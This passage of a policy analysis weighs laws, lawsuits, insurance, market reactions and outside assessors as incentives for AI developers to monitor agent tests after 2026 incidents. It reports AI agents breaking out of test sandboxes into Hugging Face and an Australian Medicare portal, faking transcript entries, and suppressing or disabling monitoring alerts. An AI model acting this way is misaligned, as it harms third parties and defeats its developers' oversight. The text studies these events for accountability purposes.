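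Bad publicity should add to the deterrent effect of a fine, but the state laws keep most of the relevant documents confidential. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk are exempt from public-records requests. The public will get annual summaries with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Publishing a full report might help an attacker, but withholding the names makes it harder for customers to identify and avoid careless suppliers. Published frameworks and Illinois's audit reports will be more useful to customers.

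Having to report may change behaviour inside the company. Every quarter, the company must write down what it has concluded about the risk of its internal models, and SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. This gives a safety team a regular occasion to raise gaps with managers, and an investigator can later compare the dated reports with what the company did. But reporting is also an easy task to measure, so in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, managers may reward staff for sending the summary on time and still not reward them for running a good monitor. SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments that the company has made, so a company that does little assessment will have little to report.

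### Whether the laws would have covered the 2026 incidents

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same narrow way. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, even though preventing such theft is a main purpose of a developer's security. A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring also counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

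Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face breach, and no known loss came near $1 billion, so the breach could meet the definition only if it involved deception. Wijk and colleagues found small faked entries in some of the agents' transcripts, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI says the agents never changed the logs its monitors use, and it could argue that the risk of a catastrophe was no greater afterwards. A developer could therefore conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report.

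The length of the deadline would also have mattered. If OpenAI had treated the takeover of its software server on 5 July as a critical safety incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, two days before the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials. Neither law would have let state officials order the tests to stop, but writing the report might have brought together what different teams knew.

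Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well, because its models mostly acted as though they were in a simulation, and they injured no one. The incidents also show a weakness in any reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and a law of this type does not penalise a company for failing to look for incidents.

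A later case at OpenAI fits the state laws' definition better. In October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). To meet the definition, the incident would still have to involve deception and a materially greater catastrophic risk. Grok's sexualised images of real people fall outside the definition, though they harmed far more people than the break-ins did.

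The EU's rules come closer to covering these events, since the Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately and has no 50-casualty threshold. However, all the known attacks from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests happened before the Commission could impose fines, and the research exemption might cover the models that were not for sale.

### California's case against OpenAI

The most prominent enforcement action so far relies on older law. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and he then served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November and accuses it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department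 of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits illegal business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of a case brought under it. The state can use these laws because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact.

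They offer Bonta more than SB 53 would. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. That would require one company to have particular protections, after the event. The suit also seeks $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Reaching the invented company's $36 million would take 14,400 of them. If each Californian customer who saw a misleading promise of safety counted as one, a company of OpenAI's size could easily pass that number.

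Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's own report supports this claim more strongly for the July restart of the tests than for the original design of the test environment. Drew Pusateri of OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. His complaint about whom the state chose to sue is fair, but other companies' failures do not show that OpenAI took enough care.

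Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, while Pusateri says the company has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and published detailed reports (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If Bonta is right, California struggled to get information from a company already subject to its transparency law. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General) shows that other states wanted more information too.

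### Paperwork, small companies and conflicting rules

Critics can say that these laws produce paperwork instead of protection, and OpenAI is their best example. When its agents attacked Hugging Face, SB 53 had applied to it for more than six months and it had published a governance framework for the new laws in May, but its evaluations were still unmonitored. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes the case for starting with structured transparency because it gives lawmakers the evidence they need for later rules without freezing a valuable technology. That is a good argument if lawmakers then act on the evidence. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates by January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which the events of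 2026 suggest is too narrow.

The objection that safety laws burden smaller companies is weaker for the American laws. An Assembly committee first added a revenue threshold to SB 53 to spare startups, according to the California State Assembly, and lawmakers later raised it fivefold. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic facts about it and report critical incidents, but SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers. As a result, a small company with a dangerous model faces little pressure to protect it. The California Legislature acknowledged in the bill that such models might need further legislation. The objection has more force in the EU, which has no revenue threshold.

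Large developers complain more about having to follow several sets of rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, argue instead that the three states have essentially created a national framework. The laws share their main definitions and much of their wording, which mostly supports Crowell & Moring's view. Latham & Watkins expect a developer already complying in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit.

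Federal action could still displace the state laws. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act soon after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Bonta's office says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, and in September he and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large models. All three state laws let a developer follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's, if state officials find it at least roughly as strict, and Illinois also expects an equivalent audit. The voluntary review set up in June would not qualify under its public terms, which do not require developers to report incidents.

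## What an incident costs the company through lawsuits, insurers, customers and investors

Fines under the state AI laws are too small to make the hypothetical company build its monitoring, but an incident can also cost a company money if victims sue, insurers raise premiums, customers leave or investors sell their shares. In the example, monitoring pays for itself once an incident costs the company $450 million more than the $300 million it already expects to lose. If these losses added that much, there would be less need for a law.

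### Share prices after ordinary data breaches

Economists use event studies to measure how investors react to a breach. They estimate how a company's share price would have moved without the news and compare that with how it actually moved in the days around the news.

*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The companies' shares lost between 0.7% and 0.9% on average over three days. But shares in similar companies tend to move together, and news of an incident makes prices more volatile. After correcting for both, the researchers could not distinguish the average loss from chance. Data breaches were followed by larger losses than other incidents, averaging 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. The median loss was only $105 million.

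Richardson, Smith and Watson reported on the LSE Business Review blog that their study found an average loss of less than 0.3%, which disappeared within days. They compared breached companies with similar ones and found no difference in later revenue or sales growth, except after rare catastrophes. Since cybercrime costs the American economy tens of billions of dollars a year, they concluded that the cost seems to fall more on the wider economy and private citizens than on individual companies. They quote a Sony security executive, Jason Spaltro, who would not "invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss", which is sound reasoning if only the company loses money.

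*Stock market reactions to favorable and unfavorable information security events* (2021) reviewed 80 studies, 75% of which found that security news could significantly affect share prices, mostly within two days of the event. One study that Maréchal and colleagues cite found a loss of 3.5% over a year.

The loss also depends on what the attacker takes. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, put the average loss at 1.1% of market value when a company lost customers' personal data. They found little effect when attackers took no consumer financial information. Even a breach of customers' data may not drive customers away. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no fall in Home Depot's revenue after the retailer disclosed such a breach.

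A small percentage loss can still be a lot of money. A 1.1% loss at a company worth $41 billion is about $450 million, and a company worth $1 trillion would lose the same amount from a lasting fall of 0.045%. But investors might not react at all to the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents mostly broke into strangers' computers and did not expose the developer's own customers.

### Investigations and claims in 2026

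The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, announced on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that on 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, on the same day, and warned in it that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By 4 November, the FTC had taken no formal action against either company.

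FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack somebody, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. He also said that logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. The Hugging Face transcripts don't fit that account well, because agents wrote in them that the attack was outside their task. But his case for liability doesn't depend on that claim, because a company can also be careless with a system that disobeys.

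Hugging Face itself decided not to sue. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to develop better defences, and for complete records of what the agents did. In a CNN interview summarised in the Russian article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish to fight large AI developers in court. On the request for computing power, he said only that talks were going well. OpenAI is also a Hugging Face customer, which is another reason not to sue.

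A public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the breach on 29 September. The group says the incident diverted its staff and money from other work (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and it accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

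The group wants a court order, not damages, so the court would not have to put a price on the harm. But part of the order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" causing unauthorised access to computers, and OpenAI could say that it expected its sandbox to contain the AI. A California law signed in 2025 prevents OpenAI from using the defence that the AI acted on its own.

OpenAI has so far faced few consequences for its agent's break-in at a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent was researching medical spending when it got in on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.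 By November, Australian police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

OpenAI's Medicare breach may cost the industry more than it costs OpenAI. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government plans to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and is considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. OpenAI's competitors would have to follow the same rules, so OpenAI would bear only part of the cost.

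The images that Grok made of real people are easier to trace than a break-in, because Grok posted them publicly and many victims could recognise themselves. But one person's damages may not cover the cost of a lawsuit. If the estimate of 3 million sexualised images is right, an average award of $150 per image would total $450 million, but xAI would face that bill only if victims could sue together or a regulator acted for them. X has also said it would treat users who made illegal images as if they had uploaded them, which puts responsibility on people who have much less money than xAI.

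### Why liability may not be enough

Liability would lead the hypothetical company to build its monitoring if it expected to pay for at least 45% of the harm an incident did to others. In practice, it may expect to pay for less.

Victims have to find out who harmed them before they can sue. The victims of the break-ins by Anthropic's models had not noticed them, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that Anthropic held the main evidence. The model that put malware online could not identify the 15 computers that had run it, and their owners had little reason to suspect an AI test. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting break-ins by their agents was voluntary, and that they would welcome a law requiring it.

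The risk of lawsuits can discourage monitoring. Logs and alerts help a company stop an attack, but victims can also use them to prove what the company knew and when. A company that records little leaves victims less evidence to use against it. Requiring companies to keep logs would remove that advantage.

Delay weakens liability further. Suppose victims have a 70% chance of proving their case and recovering everything, but the company pays five years after the decision to skip monitoring. If it discounts future costs by 10% a year, the share of the harm that it counts today is

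0.7 / 1.1⁵ ≈ 0.43.

That is just below the 45% it would take to change the decision. The outcome is different under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts treat monitoring as reasonable care, a company that builds it owes nothing even when an incident happens anyway. It then avoids liability for the full 10% chance of an incident, not just the eight percentage points that monitoring prevents. In millions of dollars, the condition becomes

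24 + 100*f* ≥ 60,

so *f* only has to reach 0.36, and the company builds the monitoring. Australia's proposed offence would create a similar incentive, because a company that had taken reasonable steps would not be guilty.

A company also cannot pay out more than it has. A startup with $400 million left after its own losses would pay at most 40% of the $1 billion in harm, even if it lost in court immediately. Anthropic could easily pay the full amount, since it has $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Only a catastrophe would cause more harm than Anthropic could pay for, and any harm beyond that limit would add nothing to what it pays.

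### What insurers could do

Insurance could make a company pay for poor security before an incident happens. Suppose courts held the invented company fully liable and an insurer covered the harm to others. The insurer's expected payout would be $100 million without monitoring and $20 million with it. If the insurer passed the difference on through a lower premium, the company would save $80 million by monitoring, more than the $60 million cost of delay.

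An insurer would have to verify that a developer's monitoring worked. If it charged every developer the same premium, insurance would make underinvestment worse, because developers would no longer pay for the harm and would get no discount for preventing it. A policy could instead make monitoring a condition of cover, but someone would still have to check the monitoring regularly, since a company may not know that a protection is off, as happened with the filters for Anthropic's contractors.

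Pricing AI risk is also difficult. Maréchal and colleagues cite a study of more than 12,000 ordinary cyber incidents in which the average cost was $6 million and the median was $170,000, so a few very expensive incidents account for most of the total. Insurers have much less experience with AI incidents than with ordinary ones. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. Insurers can gain expertise as they handle claims, but that will not give them enough money to pay for one.

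An insurer that cannot price a risk may exclude it from its policies. A rich developer would then have more reason to be careful, because it would have to pay for incidents itself. The exclusion would have less effect on a developer that expected to go bankrupt anyway, and would leave that developer's victims without compensation.

### Whether safety sells

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that safety helps the company sell its product because businesses want models they can control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). Anthropic likewise says in its IPO prospectus that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. But it also says there that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, and that new models drive usage and therefore revenue (Wang and Soni, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*,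 2026).

Both can be true, because a business will pay for an agent that doesn't delete its files but gains much less from a secure sandbox for hacking tests. Lowenstein Sandler advises businesses to check whether their contracts require AI suppliers to notify them of incidents that reach their systems. If many customers insisted on such terms, developers would have a commercial reason to monitor their tests, because they would need to detect break-ins in order to report them.

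Anthropic's business kept growing after it disclosed its incidents on 30 July. By late October, more than 1,900 customers had each paid it at least $1 million over the previous year, nearly double the number in April, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, according to thezvi.

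However, that growth was much slower than before. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Together, the figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, an increase of roughly 150%. The slowdown came in the quarter when Anthropic disclosed the incidents, but thezvi attributes it mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. Quarterly growth of 150% would have been hard to sustain even without the incidents. Anthropic may have lost some sales because of them, but total revenue isn't enough to determine how many.

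Customers who wanted a safer supplier also had few alternatives, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had disclosed escapes from their own tests. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That gives developers a reason to care about each other's security, but it also means that a careless developer bears only part of the reputational damage it causes.

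Anthropic gave investors plenty of warning before its shares began trading on 19 November. Its prospectus devotes 93 of 335 pages to risks and, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, warns that monitoring systems may be outdated or "inadvertently disabled". Such warnings are weak evidence of how seriously a company takes a risk, because they also help protect it from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders. The listing still went ahead, and the Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Investors had valued it at $965 billion before the incidents, according to Rhodes in *Anthropic confidentially files S-1 with SEC*.

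Investors may still have taken the incidents into account, since Anthropic might have been worth even more without them. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45% above it by 4 December. A loss of 1.1% would be too small to notice among such swings. If the shares typically moved by 3% a day, researchers would need about 86 separate incidents to distinguish an average three-day loss of 1.1% from chance.

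The financial cost is also uncertain, because the FTC has not finished its investigation and the lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach are recent. But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work and added monitoring before any court had ordered them to pay. Kamiya and colleagues found that ordinary companies also strengthened their risk management and cut their chief executives' bonuses after an attack. An incident can change a company's behaviour even when its share price barely moves, but the change comes only after somebody has been harmed.

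## Outside assessors and staff who raise the alarm

OpenAI and Anthropic added monitoring only after their agents had broken into other people's systems. Outside assessors, or employees who report problems, could expose a lack of monitoring earlier. But the developer usually controls what the assessors can see, and it can fire the employees.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, investigate the Hugging Face breach. The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they reported gaps in their data, for a total of six days. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

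The agreement listed seven questions. Most were about what the agents did, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, and how well OpenAI had investigated. The investigators could describe the agents' behaviour in detail, but they had no mandate to say whether OpenAI had neglected its monitoring.

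OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later break-ins to OpenAI's systems. The investigators could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by keyword, and ended with about 1,300. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the research model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, reportedly for its own researchers too. METR had asked for much more in a proposal it published the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data, and it expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

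Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran the other 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and could not rule out that the reviewing agents had lied.

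OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they describe.

### Closer access at Anthropic

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

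Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but it cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. METR can object publicly to redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less access, and those in its lowest tier need its approval to publish.

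METR published its first report under closer access on 5 November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for 11 weeks. That is more than seven times the working days spent on the OpenAI investigation. METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

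The access still revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements that outsiders could not have seen. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An assessor with this kind of access could also compare a company's public claims about monitoring with its internal records.

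### Four narrower agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. All four study how AI models behave or work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the four groups will publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Publication | Redaction |
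|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Seven questions about agents' behaviour | Six days; about 1,300 transcripts; main model unavailable | One public report | Any non-public information except the general terms |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff; no customer data, privileged information or model design | No company veto | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly |
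| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Whether models could covertly resist their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; selected models and records; approved staff | Two reports; information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI, November | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; a broader monitoring review still under discussion | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent | Confidential information |
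| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models; selected tests and transcripts | Nothing about internal-only models | Non-public information; a board committee gets the full text |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, November | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access", not further defined | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |

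Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal-only. However, Transluce will say which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

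In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Goodfire's work looks more like help for OpenAI's researchers than an inspection of them. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

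The assessors cannot use Slack, where staff discuss their work. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* says that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore cannot tell Apollo about a missing monitor in confidence. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluators, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for caution, since assessors may also work for its rivals. Anthropic gives the same reason for withholding its model designs.

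### Whether an assessor can afford to report neglect

METR is open about its dependence on the companies. In their report on the breach, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew harsh findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. They said this affected their judgement calls while drafting and redacting the report, but they stand by its conclusions. Some earlier terms were stricter. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

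This dependence makes a clean report less informative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has neglected its monitoring, and that an assessor never reports neglect where there is none. If the assessor reports real neglect nine times in ten, a clean report lowers the chance to 9%. If the assessor reports it only four times in ten for fear of losing access, a clean report lowers the chance to 38%. If the agreement excludes monitoring, a clean report leaves the chance at 50%.

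An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these incentives can be changed. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened when some factories were randomly assigned auditors instead. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. METR already refuses payment, but developers still choose their assessors and can decline to invite them back.

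Even an independent team may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, and Krell noted that banks get whole teams. His company sells security services, but his objection is fair. Six people could still check whether every evaluation has a monitor, if their agreement allows it.

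### Three dismissals

Outsiders depend on employees to tell them where to look. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. All three wanted the industry to keep models' written reasoning readable.

The dispute followed a 1 September report in The Information that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni said investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential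 to The Information.

Each researcher says OpenAI gave a different reason. Korbak said he was told it was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni said he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal with Greenblatt, but said he had removed company secrets and had permission to discuss it. Wang said she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and reported the mistake within minutes. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI gave them nothing in writing.

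OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' open letter covered. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was forgiving of good-faith mistakes. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR each of the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

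OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, which policies they broke, or when. It is normal for OpenAI to want to keep employment matters private, and disappearing messages make a leak investigation harder. But Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would also have good reason to deny it. The researchers also want to protect their reputations. Their letter says OpenAI was working out its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, so the policies may have been less clear than OpenAI says. The written rules from July and August would help settle this, as would knowing how OpenAI treated others who used Signal with outsiders.

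Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly against critics. The dismissals may discourage staff from giving warnings, whatever the motive. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. This is second-hand, but people who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired have reason to avoid any like it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 also involved a document he had shared with outside researchers.

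### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

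If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter. Warnings can then reach the board even if managers would prefer to suppress them.

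SB 53 might still not protect someone who warned about weak monitoring. If the company's framework promised the monitoring, failing to do it would violate the act. Otherwise, the employee would need to link the gap to a catastrophe large enough to meet the law's casualty or damage threshold. Few people could have made that case about OpenAI's hacking tests before July. An engineer who maintains sandboxes might not count as a covered employee. Korbak, Balesni and Wang's internal warnings about less readable models might qualify, but the act does not list outside assessors or journalists among the people staff can report to.

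California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only when they report suspected lawbreaking. The laws in New York and Illinois also cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even when the conduct is legal. Those laws would protect more warnings about monitoring, though OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and an employee there could argue that a lack of monitoring breaches the duty to reduce systemic risks. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November, its American staff have also had federal protection for reporting suspected fraud against shareholders, such as a knowingly false claim about monitoring.

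Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, and it was still in committee at the end of that year. As introduced, it protects both employees and contractors who report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A warning about weak monitoring would fit that wording much better than SB 53's, because the danger would not have to reach a casualty threshold. The bill still would not protect a disclosure to METR unless METR were acting for an authority the bill names.

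### Who can stop a launch

A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the Safety and Security Committee on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company can require protective measures and halt a model's release. The power to halt releases would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model. The committee could have required monitors on the tests, but only if someone had told it they were missing.

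Transluce's agreement helps with that, because the committee will receive the complete report even if OpenAI redacts the public one. Transluce can also go directly to the committee with disputes over access. Outside findings can therefore reach the committee without going through the executives responsible for launches, though only on the subject Transluce agreed to study.

A committee that meets occasionally cannot oversee tests that run day and night. Overseeing them requires a security chief who can pause work immediately and whose pay and budget do not depend on the launch. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes part of the way. It calls for a senior executive who is responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management and who does not also run research or product development. At OpenAI, Thibault Sottiaux leads both product development and the new security sprint, roles that the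 Code would separate.

NASA's experience with the shuttle shows that a separate office is not enough if the people it checks control its money. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts may do more than a new title, because it makes pausing the default.

### Evidence from older industries

The best evidence that inspections prevent harm comes from ordinary workplaces. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared randomly inspected California workplaces with similar ones that inspectors had not visited. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found that banks receiving more attention from supervisors made safer loans, without growing more slowly or earning less.

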